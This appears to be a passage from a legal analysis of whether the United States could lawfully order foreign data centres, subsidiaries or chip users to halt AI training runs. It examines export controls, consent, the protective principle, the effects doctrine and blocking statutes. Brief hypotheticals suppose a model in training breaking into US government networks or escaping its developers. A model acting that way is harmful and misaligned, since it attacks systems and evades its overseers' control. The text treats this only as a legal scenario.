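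The argument that form cannot decide legality is stronger, and the 1987 Restatement partly accepts it, despite setting a lighter burden of justification for orders to the parent. A host state could use the argument to attack orders to parents, but the United States could also use it to defend orders to subsidiaries. The argument is also awkward for a host state whose own case depends on form, such as a claim that a subsidiary is Saudi because it was incorporated in Saudi Arabia, even though people in California make all its decisions.

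Li proposes replacing the formal distinction with two tests, which are not existing law. Under the first, the link a state relies on must be related to the state's purpose. Rules on group accounting pass, because investors treat the group as one business. Sanctions probably fail, because owning a foreign company has no necessary connection with American policy towards Iran. The second test is proportionality, which weighs the state's purpose against the burden on the company and on the host state's authority. Li thinks a rule is more likely to fail if it punishes the parent for the subsidiary's conduct without finding the parent at fault.

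A halt order could pass the first test if the parent had designed the dangerous model, since the parent would then be a source of the danger. An order meant to keep AI investment in the United States would look more like a sanction. Proportionality would be harder to satisfy, because a complete stop would override the host state's decision to allow the training. Li also recommends that states give reasons and let affected foreigners challenge the measures. US officials could follow that advice by pausing the run while the host state presented its own safety evidence.

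### What European states require of parents

European governments cannot easily object to all regulation of subsidiaries through their parent companies, because they do it themselves. Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010 makes it a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people or companies acting on its behalf, including subsidiaries. Sweett Group, a British construction services company, had to pay £2.25 million in 2016 over a subsidiary's corrupt payments to win a contract in the UAE. The section does not directly cover foreign subsidiaries that do no business in Britain. Li considers this limit consistent with Britain's long-standing rejection of jurisdiction based on control.

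France's 2016 anti-corruption law, known as Sapin II, requires large companies to run anti-bribery programmes that include staff training and whistleblowing procedures. According to Li, the law expressly extends this duty to the foreign subsidiaries of French companies that publish consolidated accounts, although a subsidiary complies if its parent runs the programme across the group. He thinks France is unlikely to fine the subsidiaries directly. Still, the law makes it harder for France to argue that a state may never address a rule to its companies' foreign subsidiaries.

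The EU's main law of this kind is the due-diligence directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It requires large companies to identify, prevent and end certain harms to human rights and the environment, including harms in their subsidiaries' operations. EU lawmakers narrowed it in February 2026. It now covers these companies:

- EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion;
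- non-EU companies with turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU;
- the ultimate parents of groups that reach the same thresholds;
- some companies with large franchising or licensing businesses in the EU.

National authorities will be able to order a company to stop breaching its duties, and to take interim measures if there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm. Fines may not exceed 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The 2026 changes also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability (CSR in Deutschland, *Omnibus 1 directive comes into force*), so national law will decide whether victims can sue. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law and must apply most of it from 26 July 2029 (EAPIL, *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, 2026).

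The table compares these duties, and the one in the EU's Russia sanctions, with a strict halt order.

| Rule | What the parent must do | How the parent can defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| UK Bribery Act, section 7 | Prevent bribery on its behalf, including by subsidiaries | Prove that it had adequate procedures |
| Sapin II | Run an anti-corruption programme across the group | Show that the programme exists and meets the requirements |
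| EU sanctions on Russia | Use best efforts to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions | Show that it did what it could |
| EU due-diligence directive | Take appropriate measures against listed harms | Show that its measures suited the harm and its own powers |
| Halt order | Make the subsidiary stop training | Only by showing that the training stopped, unless the order allows other defences |

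Most of the European duties concern how a parent supervises its group. A parent can comply fully with the Bribery Act, for example, even if a subsidiary pays a bribe. A strict halt order would instead require the parent to achieve a result at a particular site on a particular day.

The due-diligence directive comes closest to a command to stop work abroad. If a subsidiary's mine in a third country were poisoning the local water supply, and the parent could end the harm only by closing the mine, a European authority's order to comply might amount to an order to close it. By contrast, a company has to suspend dealings with independent business partners only as a last resort, and not if it can justify a finding that suspension would do manifestly more harm.

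US lawyers could cite the directive to defend orders to US parent companies. From 2029 a European authority could order a Delaware company to end a harm caused by its subsidiary in Brazil, with the group's sales in Europe as the only basis for jurisdiction. That goes further than a US order to a US company. European governments would answer that the directive protects rights and natural resources covered by international agreements, which many host states have also accepted, while no such agreement forbids training a dangerous model. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the order's purpose, and governments that rely on it accept in principle that an order can be addressed to the parent.

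European courts also look past corporate form in competition cases. In *Imperial Chemical Industries* (1972), the European Court of Justice attributed the conduct of subsidiaries inside the Community to a parent outside it. De Schutter explains that this required the parent to have had decisive influence over the subsidiaries and to have used it. The decision supports holding a parent responsible for a training run it directs. It gives less support to ordering the parent to stop the run, because the subsidiaries in that case operated in the territory of the authority imposing the penalty.

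### Using ownership or withdrawing support

A parent can obey a halt order by using its powers as owner to instruct the subsidiary's managers, vote its shares or replace the directors. It may make these decisions in California, but their purpose is to change what a foreign company does abroad. The host state's company law determines whether those decisions are effective, and local directors may have duties that prevent them from simply following the parent's instructions.

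The parent can also stop supplying what the training run needs from the United States. Its engineers may monitor the run remotely, restart it when chips fail and send corrections to the code. The parent may also control the accounts that let local staff use the software. An order to stop this support regulates what an American company and its employees do in California, so the United States can base its jurisdiction on territory as well as nationality. The order could also work in Variant B, where the parent can be outvoted, or when a subsidiary's directors refuse to cooperate.

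The host state's best response is that the order still depends on what happens abroad, since the same engineers could do the same work for a data centre in Texas. Li describes a similar disagreement about laws that restrict access to a country's market because of a company's conduct elsewhere. Bartels treats such a law as extraterritorial because it depends on something abroad, while Scott calls it a "territorial extension" because it applies only when there is a link to the regulating state's territory. A ban on remote support has a stronger territorial link than most of those laws, because the prohibited work takes place in the United States.

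Li's first test would put some limits on this method. He objects to US laws that cut foreign companies off from American banks to make them stop investing in Iran, because bank loans have nothing to do with Iranian oil. Remote engineers, by contrast, take part in the training that US officials want to stop. But if the officials ordered the parent to withdraw the host state's hospital software until the training stopped, they would be using an unrelated service as leverage, and the host state would have a much stronger objection.

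Model weights raise a further difficulty because the subsidiary may already have copies. If the weights are still in the United States, the parent can refuse to send them. If they are encrypted on servers in Abu Dhabi and the parent keeps the key in California, it can withhold the key. Deleting the files remotely is more intrusive, since it happens on a machine in the host state and may break that state's laws on property or computer misuse. If US officials deleted the files without the host state's consent, they would be exercising enforcement jurisdiction on its territory.

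Training may not stop immediately if the parent withdraws its support. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they can resume after a fault. A local team with a recent copy, the code and enough skill could continue without the parent. This could be worse for safety than leaving the parent involved, because the people who knew the model best would no longer be watching it. US officials worried about the model itself would do better to require an orderly shutdown before the parent withdraws its engineers.

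### Sovereign clouds and local boards

European governments already worry that an American supplier could cut them off. In 2025 Microsoft disconnected the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court from its services after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though the company said it never suspended services to the court itself. An American company can thus carry out US policy abroad even if the United States gives no order to the foreign organisation that uses its services.

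In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said that a board of European nationals would oversee its European data centres, and that it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. These promises address something close to a halt order, but Microsoft did not promise to disobey one, and it would still have to comply if it lost.

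At a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, could not guarantee under oath that data from French public bodies would never go to the US government without French consent, though he said this had never happened, according to Heise's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft acknowledged it could not oppose an American injunction for data hosted in France. But the company said it would challenge US demands for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*.

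The testimony was about handing over data, so it does not show what would happen if the United States ordered Microsoft to stop a service. A company can copy data without interrupting its customers, who may never find out. Stopping a data centre is visible, and local staff may have to cooperate. Microsoft's local managers might therefore have more chance to resist an order to stop a service than a demand for data. But the testimony suggests that an American parent will eventually obey a binding US order, even if doing so embarrasses it in Europe.

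The protection a sovereign cloud gives depends on who owns and operates it. Microsoft promises that European staff control operations and access to its version, and that customers control their encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Customer-held encryption can protect data from a US demand, but it does not keep the service running. Amazon has gone further by setting up a separate German company, managed by EU citizens, for its European Sovereign Cloud. But Amazon still owns it, so the United States could order the American parent to replace managers who refused to stop a service.

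Bleu, a French cloud company that uses Microsoft's technology, has better protection because Orange and Capgemini own it. Microsoft cannot dismiss Bleu's directors, so a US order to Microsoft could not stop Bleu's operations through share ownership. Such an order could still forbid Microsoft to provide updates and technical support. Bleu might run its existing software for some time, but the software would become less secure without fixes for newly discovered faults.

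Some French and EU bodies have chosen providers without an American parent. A speaker at a 2026 inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, welcomed the decision of the Health Data Hub, which manages French health data, to use the French provider Scaleway. The speaker also said that the European Commission was using Scaleway and other European companies to move its agencies' systems. A US order to a Delaware parent would not directly affect such a provider, though the provider might still depend on American chips or software.

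A host state could apply the same ideas to AI training. It could require local approval before the parent replaced the subsidiary's directors, and ensure that local engineers had the code, the keys and recent copies of the model, though any engineers who were US citizens would remain personally subject to US orders. The parent could then truthfully say it had no power to stop the run, which would give it a defence if the halt order required only its best efforts. Under a strict order it could still face a fine, and US officials might argue that it had given up control to evade regulation. That accusation would be more plausible if the developer made the changes after officials had threatened to act.

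Developers would also have commercial reasons to refuse. An ordinary cloud customer wants to protect its own data from the American supplier, but in a training run the code and weights are usually the American developer's most valuable secrets. To make a subsidiary fully independent, the developer would have to give those secrets to a company it could no longer control. A host state is more likely to get such an arrangement for a model it helped pay for, or one that a local company already owns.

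## Chips, consent and national security as other grounds for US orders

If a local company owns both the data centre and the model, as can happen in Variant C, US officials have no American parent or shareholder on which to base a halt order. They could still cite the American technology in the chips, conditions that the operator or its government accepted in order to buy the chips, or a threat to US security. These grounds do not depend on who owns the company, so officials could also use them in Variants A and B if their claim to regulate American-owned companies failed.

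### Controls that follow the chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers US controls on commercial exports. Its regulations cover things as well as people. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, lists the main categories:

- goods of US origin, wherever they are;
- foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled American parts or software;
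- certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software.

Shipping such an item from one foreign country to another is a "re-export" and may require a US licence. American officials have enforced these controls against foreigners for decades. In 1953 they barred a Dutch trading company from American trade for diverting antibiotics and insecticides.

The direct product category matters most for AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, so a chip can travel from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the chip is still subject to US controls because American technology went into making it. The United States has more than a dozen of these rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

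The rule for advanced computing chips applies to every destination. The bureau kept that scope in November 2026, when it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing chips worldwide that it had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the bureau also removed the plan's export classification for model weights. Officials who wanted to control a half-trained model in Abu Dhabi would therefore need another legal basis, such as the kind of letter Anthropic received in June.

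The European Communities rejected US claims to jurisdiction based on the American origin of goods and technology in paragraph 8 of their 1982 protest against the pipeline regulations, saying that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". They said they knew of no rule that let a state regulate people abroad because of the goods those people held. They also cited decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp as confirming that US jurisdiction does not follow American goods once a ship has unloaded them in another country.

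This is a convincing reply to the nationality principle. Voetelink, who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, makes the same point forty years later: the principle covers people and companies but not items, which have no legal personality. But US lawyers could argue that the United States let its technology leave on certain conditions, and that those conditions form a genuine connection between the country and whoever uses the technology later. That argument does not depend on a chip having US nationality as an engineer can.

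They could also cite the behaviour of other governments. Voetelink reports that US export controls generally cause little conflict with allies, and treats the pipeline dispute as an exception. This is some evidence that allies accept US controls, but mostly controls on where goods may go. A government may be glad that the United States keeps missile parts from a hostile country. It can also accept that its companies may not resell Nvidia chips to China without accepting that Washington may decide what those companies compute with the chips they keep.

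### Refusing new chips and forbidding the use of old ones

The United States has much more freedom to withhold chips than to give orders about chips already abroad. The table ranks four measures, leaving aside any treaty that limits them.

| US measure | Link to the United States | Strength in international law |
|---|---|---|
| Stop chips from leaving the United States | Territory | Strong |
| Forbid Nvidia to supply the host state from anywhere | Nationality of the supplier | Strong |
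| Forbid a Taiwanese manufacturer or Emirati reseller to supply the chips | American technology in the chips | Disputed |
| Order a foreign data centre to stop using chips it already has | American technology in the chips | Weak, unless the operator's government agreed |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works mainly by controlling the supply of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

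Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty for continuing without one is the loss of future chips, which could matter more to an operator planning a five-gigawatt campus than any single training run.

Host governments face similar pressure. The bureau said it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. A host state would struggle to contest these measures under customary law because they mostly concern what the United States buys and sells.

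US officials can nevertheless extend controls on a chip's supply to its use in two ways. One is through the definition of a "transfer (in-country)", which in US regulations includes a change in an item's end use even if the item never moves. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers such changes whether or not the chip's current holder took part in the original sale.

The other is General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, finance, service or use an item if they know that someone has broken the export regulations in connection with it. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using certain Chinese chips could lead to fines or imprisonment, because designing or making them had probably required a US licence that might not have been obtained. The US government already claims that using a chip abroad can break American law, though only after an earlier violation.

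Officials could combine the two in a halt order:

1. The bureau declares that training a certain kind of model is an end use that needs a licence.
2. It informs the data centre's operator and refuses the licence.
3. If the operator goes ahead, the bureau treats the change of use as an unlicensed transfer.
4. General Prohibition 10 then forbids anyone who knows about the violation to use, finance or repair the chips.

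The third step would be the hardest to defend for a training run already under way. An operator that keeps training the same model on the same chips has arguably changed nothing, so officials would have to argue that new evidence of danger made this a different use. They might also lack the statutory power, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Voetelink describes it, lets the president control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and does not mention use separately.

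Even if American courts accepted the order, the host state's main objection would remain. An Emirati operator that decides what to compute in Abu Dhabi is acting on Emirati territory, and calling the decision a "transfer" does not create a new link with the United States.

### The conditions on AI chips in late 2026

The United States would have a better argument if the operator had agreed to the restriction. Chip buyers have agreed to some restrictions. According to Morgan Lewis, when the US government announced that it would authorise chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, it said the licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

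The US has since largely replaced licences with approvals for advanced chip exports to the UAE. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the UAE in a more favourable export group and began approving individual recipients of advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology among the reasons. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the UAE government and approved companies can now receive AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and US companies and their local subsidiaries, such as those of Amazon and xAI.

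An exporter must check that the recipient and all end users have the right approval, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The July rule covers only the UAE, so a Saudi project such as the AI Zone must rely on its own licences and agreements.

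The chip rules also favour American-owned companies. The licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security extended in November to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau uses a similar test against Chinese groups. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence wherever the company itself is.

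US officials could therefore accuse the subsidiary in Variant A of claiming to be American when it buys chips and Emirati when it receives a halt order. The host state could answer that the bureau was deciding only who may buy chips, not whose laws govern everything the buyer does with them. Similarly, a local company that agrees to be treated as foreign for investment arbitration keeps its nationality for other purposes.

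The conditions described so far help officials find out who is using the chips, prevent diversion and stop further deliveries, but none expressly allows the United States to suspend a training run by an approved user. The export regulations let the Commerce Department suspend or revoke a licence without notice, but that mainly affects chips not yet delivered. It is much less clear that revoking a licence to ship a chip also ends the right to use it after it arrives.

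Individual licences and agreements between governments may go further, and the US government does not routinely publish them. A host government that expects a dispute should check its own copies for terms such as these:

- a right for the US government to suspend use of the chips or disable them;
- a promise to follow US export rules as Washington changes them;
- a ban on specified kinds of training;
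- a duty to help carry out US orders.

Future conditions could be stricter. In early 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have required foreign operators of the largest AI clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure before buying the chips. The department then withdrew the draft but kept working on new rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai had objected that the draft required largely one-way disclosure, including of the specific purpose of a buyer's data centre. That information would make it easier for officials to decide which runs to stop.

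### Whether a buyer's promise gives the United States jurisdiction

The 1982 pipeline regulations also relied on consent by contract. They covered certain foreign products made with American technology if, among other possibilities, the company using that technology had agreed in a contract to obey US export rules. The European Communities objected in paragraph 11 of their protest that a private contract could not give the United States regulatory power that international law did not allow it, and that a company could not prevent its own state from objecting.

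The stronger answer is that the right to object belongs to the state, so a company cannot give it away. The United States long made the same argument about Calvo clauses, in which foreign investors in Latin America promised not to ask their home states for help. In the *North American Dredging* case of 1926, a commission set up by the United States and Mexico held that such a promise could bind the company but could not remove its government's right to object to breaches of international law.

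Voetelink gives consent more weight. He thinks it may be the best explanation for why US export controls cause so little conflict, since foreign buyers sign end-use certificates and contracts that contain the American conditions. These documents bind the buyer directly, while US law binds it only indirectly. He concedes in a footnote that the choice can be forced, because foreign customers often depend heavily on the American defence industry. Data centres depend on Nvidia in a similar way.

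These views are easier to reconcile once the remedy is specified. If an operator promises to stop training on request and then refuses, the supplier can end its support or sue for breach of contract, even if the US government has no jurisdiction over the operator. The government does need jurisdiction to impose a fine or bring a criminal charge, and a private promise is a poor basis for either when the operator's own government objects.

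The date and wording of the promise also matter. The 1982 regulations restricted products made with American technology even if the technology was not controlled when it left the United States. A company that had promised to obey US export rules therefore faced a ban that did not exist when it signed. A data centre that accepts the rules "as amended" takes the same risk, while one that accepts only the rules in force when it signs can argue that it never agreed to halt orders.

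The Community's argument fails if the host government itself agreed. The right to object to foreign regulation on a state's territory belongs to that state, which can waive it. Under general international law, an act that would otherwise breach a state's rights is lawful if the state validly consented to it and the act stays within the limits of that consent.

For example, a foreign government that buys weapons directly from the US government signs a letter of offer and acceptance. It promises not to transfer the weapons without American permission and agrees to let US officials check how it uses them. Voetelink points out that this agreement binds the buyer, so the United States does not need to apply its own law abroad.

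A similar agreement on AI chips could include a right to suspend training, and a host state that agreed to that would lose most of its case against a US order to stop. A general commitment to protect American technology is much narrower. It would cover smuggled chips and perhaps stolen weights, but US lawyers would struggle to extend it to a training run by an approved company on chips it lawfully holds. Their argument would be stronger if the UAE had also promised to prevent uses that threaten US security.

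The host state could also dispute who gave the consent. G42 and HUMAIN have ties to their governments, but a signature from either company is not automatically a promise by the state. A joint statement by two leaders may be only a political commitment. Even a binding agreement to obey US rules would not let American agents enter a data centre to enforce them unless it also permitted such entry.

### The protective principle

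US officials could also invoke the protective principle by arguing that the training threatens the United States. The principle does not depend on consent or nationality, so it would cover an Emirati company that had bought its chips secondhand and signed nothing.

A halt order would probably invoke national security. In 1982, the European Communities argued that Washington was pursuing foreign policy. The host state could repeat that argument only if officials mixed the two purposes, as the bureau did in November when it described threats to US "national security or foreign policy interests".

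A state must do more than invoke security to rely on the protective principle. The European Communities took their definition of the principle from the second Restatement, the American summary of the law then in use. It covers foreign conduct that threatens a state's security or the operation of its governmental functions, but only if states with reasonably developed legal systems generally recognise the conduct as a crime. Voetelink omits this condition but also describes the principle as narrow.

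The case for applying the principle to a dangerous training run has some force. The principle does not require actual harm, so officials could act before the model was finished. Voetelink explains that it exists partly because the state where the conduct happens may not be harmed and may have no law against the conduct. That could be true of a host state that regards the run mainly as an industrial project. The US government has already linked training to security. In its November rule, the bureau said that access to such computing power could help train models for developing weapons of mass destruction or for cyber-attacks.

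National security is a difficult ground for US orders. Training a powerful model is not generally a crime, and American companies do it legally in Texas. Most of the accepted examples, such as espionage, involve people who act deliberately against a state, whereas a developer with a safety problem usually wants the model to work properly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's findings also concern a different danger. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using third-country data centres to get around existing restrictions ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). That does not establish that an approved Emirati or American developer threatens the United States.

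Other governments could also invoke a broad version of the principle. Chinese officials could order a developer to stop training a model in Texas on the grounds that it might help the United States disable China's air defences. Washington would certainly reject such an order. US lawyers would therefore need a version of the principle that covers a catastrophic danger but not every technology a rival could use in war.

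The United States could limit its use of the protective principle to cases where there is specific evidence of a serious attack or loss of control and the host state has not acted effectively. For example, American engineers might find that a model in training had broken into US government networks from a data centre abroad. That would be close to espionage or sabotage, which states widely treat as crimes. If the operator had seen the evidence and continued anyway, it could no longer call the danger accidental. The protective principle would probably support an order to stop that run, at least until the operator or the host government had contained the model.

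At the other extreme, an order based on the fear that a foreign model would outperform American ones would fail. The hard cases are in between, such as a model that performs alarmingly well on tests of biological knowledge but has harmed nobody. Officials would strengthen their argument if they banned the same training at home and persuaded other countries to make it a crime. Until then, the host state could argue more convincingly that ordinary training, even of a very capable model, is outside the principle.

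### The effects doctrine

The effects doctrine requires direct, foreseeable and substantial effects in the regulating state, but not a threat to the state itself. In the version the European Communities cited in 1982, the effects must also be part of a crime or a civil wrong in that state.

Voetelink notes that the doctrine has since gained acceptance, particularly in competition law, but is still controversial. His examples include *Gencor* (1999), in which the EU's Court of First Instance accepted jurisdiction over a proposed merger if it was foreseeable that the merger would have an "immediate and substantial effect" in the Community. The merger would have combined platinum businesses in South Africa. The competition authority there had not opposed it, but the European Commission prohibited it.

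*Gencor* supports the US position more than the older cases do because the Commission acted on a forecast, which weakens the objection that a half-finished training run has not yet affected anyone. A European government would also find it awkward to argue that a state may never stop a lawful project abroad before harm occurs.

But the Commission was making a familiar kind of forecast. It knew how much platinum the companies sold and could estimate how a merger would affect competition in Europe. The harm from an AI model usually depends on several later events. The developer has to finish training the model and then release it or lose control of it, and someone may then have to use it in an attack. A court could reasonably find such effects too indirect. If the danger was that the model would escape during training, fewer steps would separate the training run from the harm, but officials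 would still have to show that an escape was likely to cause damage in the United States.

It would be especially hard to decide whether a small chance of an enormous disaster counts as foreseeable harm. If a run had a one in a hundred chance of causing a million American deaths, the expected toll would be 10,000, and most governments would want to prevent it. But many lawyers would hesitate to call a harm foreseeable when it has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, and cases about prices and market shares give little guidance. US officials with such evidence would do better to rely on the protective principle, which applies to threats.

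### Ranking the grounds for each variant

The table ranks the grounds for ordering a data centre's operator to stop training, from strongest to weakest. It leaves out orders to American parent companies, tenants and suppliers.

| Ground | Variant A: wholly owned subsidiary | Variant B: joint venture with a local majority | Variant C: local owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government agreed to suspensions | Strong if the wording covers the run | Strong, but a state-owned partner's signature may not be enough | Strong, and covers an owner with no American shareholders |
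| Protective principle | Good only with specific evidence of a grave threat | The same, and more useful because the local majority can outvote the US partner | The same, and the best argument if the host government agreed to nothing |
| Operator's own promises | Limited, since the parent may have made the subsidiary sign | Limited, and weaker still if only the US partner signed | Limited, though G42 or a similar owner made its own decision |
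| Effects doctrine | Weak, but better if the model will return to the United States | Weak, especially for a model meant for local customers | Weak, particularly if the owner only rents out computing power |
| American technology in the chips | Weak by itself | Weak by itself | Weak by itself |

Officials would usually start with an American parent, cloud operator or tenant. They would need these grounds mainly if no such company could stop the run, for example because the local owner in Variant C had taken it over or was training its own model.

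Consent is also the ground that the host government can do most about in advance. When the approvals for G42 and Core42 come up for renewal in April 2027, the UAE could offer stronger protection against smuggling and theft, and state in writing that these measures do not let the United States suspend training on its territory. Washington might refuse, or ask for a right to suspend training in return for more chips. The UAE would then have to decide how much control over its data centres to trade for chips.

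## Blocking statutes that forbid compliance

A host state that never agreed to let the United States suspend training can pass a law, called a blocking statute, that forbids companies on its territory to obey a US halt order. The United States can still issue the order, but the subsidiary's managers would break local law by carrying it out. The EU, the United Kingdom and China all have blocking statutes but have rarely used them, so many questions about them are still open.

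### The EU regulation of 1996

The best-known example is the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996). EU governments adopted it in response to two American laws passed that year. The Helms-Burton Act tightened the embargo on Cuba. It let Americans whose property the Cuban government had confiscated sue foreign companies that used it, and barred the people involved, their spouses and their young children from entering the United States. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act penalised foreign companies that invested in those countries' oil industries. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation, *EC/USA, Helms-Burton Act*, describes the targets as foreign laws that "purport to regulate" people and companies under the member states' jurisdiction.

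The regulation applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, all of which are American and concern Cuba or Iran. The Treasury's Cuba regulations, which cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, have been listed since 1996. In 2018, after President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement, the European Commission added newer Iran sanctions to the annex. According to the entry for the 2012 Iran act, one of the act's bans applies to "foreign subsidiaries owned or controlled by US persons". Another entry covers the re-export of American goods to Iran. The EU has therefore already blocked US rules based on ownership and US rules that still apply to goods after export, but only for trade with Cuba and Iran.

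Article 11 defines who must follow the regulation, and for companies the test is incorporation. A company formed in the EU is covered whoever owns it, so the regulation applies to the Irish subsidiary of a Delaware parent but not to the parent. A branch of the Delaware company is not covered as a company, but Article 11 also covers any individual working in the EU in a professional capacity. An American engineer posted to a Dublin branch could therefore have duties under the regulation that the engineer's employer does not.

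The main duties and rights are in five articles.

| Article | Rule | What it means for a US-owned EU subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anyone whose financial interests a listed law affects must tell the Commission within 30 days | The directors and managers have this duty too, so Brussels should learn even of an order that US officials sent privately |
| 4 | No one may recognise or enforce a foreign judgment or official decision that gives effect to a listed law | US officials cannot collect a fine from the subsidiary's European assets |
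| 5 | No one covered may comply with a listed law, by acting or by deliberately failing to act | The managers may not carry out the order unless the Commission authorises it |
| 6 | Anyone covered may recover damages, including legal costs, from whoever caused them | A customer that lost money could sue, possibly including the subsidiary |
| 9 | Each member state sets its own penalties | The risk of disobeying Brussels depends on the country |

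Under Article 5, the Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. A committee of member states votes on each draft authorisation. The criteria the Commission published for these decisions in 2018 include whether the applicant has a substantial link with the foreign country, such as a parent company there. This criterion would favour an American-owned subsidiary.

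Article 6 looks like the most threatening provision for American companies. A successful claimant can have the defendant's assets in the EU seized and sold, including shares in European companies. In Variant B, the joint venture, a local customer whose model was never finished might try to take the US partner's shares, but would first have to show that the partner caused the loss. Suing the US government would be much harder because of state immunity in foreign courts, which Ruys and Ryngaert call a hurdle.

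### Bank Melli and the burden of proof

Companies that cancel a contract to obey American sanctions rarely say so. They give a commercial reason or none. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), its main judgment on the EU's blocking statute.

Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, bought its telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. The United States put the bank on its sanctions list in November 2018. Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts within two weeks, although the bank had always paid on time. It also cancelled the contracts of several other Iranian-linked customers in Germany. Telekom's parent group made about half of its turnover in the United States. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to continue the services until the ordinary notice period ended. The bank appealed, arguing that even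 an ordinary cancellation was void if its purpose was to comply with US sanctions, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU blocking regulation.

The Court's answer has three parts:

- Article 5 applies even if no American court or official has ordered the company to do anything. A company that complies in advance, out of caution, can break it.
- A company may still cancel a contract without giving reasons if national law allows that. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, the company has to prove that it had another reason.
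- A national court may annul the cancellation, but only if the effects on the company are not disproportionate.

The last part comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. A court must weigh the aims of the regulation against the likelihood and size of the losses the company would suffer if it had to keep its customer. The court can also consider whether the company asked the Commission for an authorisation.

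The second part helps claimants, who seldom have access to a company's internal discussions. The third part limits that benefit, because the more damage the United States could do to a company, the stronger the company's argument that European law should not make it resist. A subsidiary whose parent earns almost all its income in the United States could argue this very strongly, although a court might refuse to count the parent's losses as the subsidiary's own.

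### Contracts when the US law is not listed

If the US law is outside the annex, Article 5 does not affect the contract, and the result depends mostly on what the parties agreed and which country's law they chose. A customer can still win. In 2014, a Hamburg court held that the American-owned insurer had to pay for the damaged Iranian cargo, four years before the EU added the US rule on American-owned companies to the annex.

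*Lamesa v Cynergy* (2019), the English case about unpaid interest, had the opposite outcome because of a clause in the loan agreement. Lamesa, a Cypriot company, had lent Cynergy, a British bank, £30 million. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned Viktor Vekselberg, the Russian businessman who ultimately owned Lamesa, and Cynergy stopped paying interest. The agreement excused the borrower for withholding money "in order to comply with any mandatory provision of law". Lamesa argued that US law could not be mandatory for a British bank dealing with a Cypriot company in sterling. The judge held that the clause covered the risk of US penalties, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020.

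The EU regulation did not forbid Cynergy, the borrower, to withhold the money, because the regulation's annex did not list the American sanctions on Russia. The regulation's wording even helped Cynergy in the Court of Appeal. Article 5 forbids people to "comply" with listed American laws, and the judges took this as a sign that European lawyers regarded obeying such laws as compliance, even when the laws only threatened foreigners with retaliation.

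Many international contracts use English law and contain similar wording. If a host-state company has bought computing time from a US-owned data centre, its contract might therefore excuse the data centre for stopping. The customer can avoid this by limiting the clause to the law of the host state when it signs.

### What happens to companies that comply

Member states' penalties vary widely. In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000, while some other countries treat a breach as a crime. According to Locke Lord (2021), governments have rarely enforced the penalties in blocking statutes. One reason is probably that they would be punishing the companies the statutes were meant to protect.

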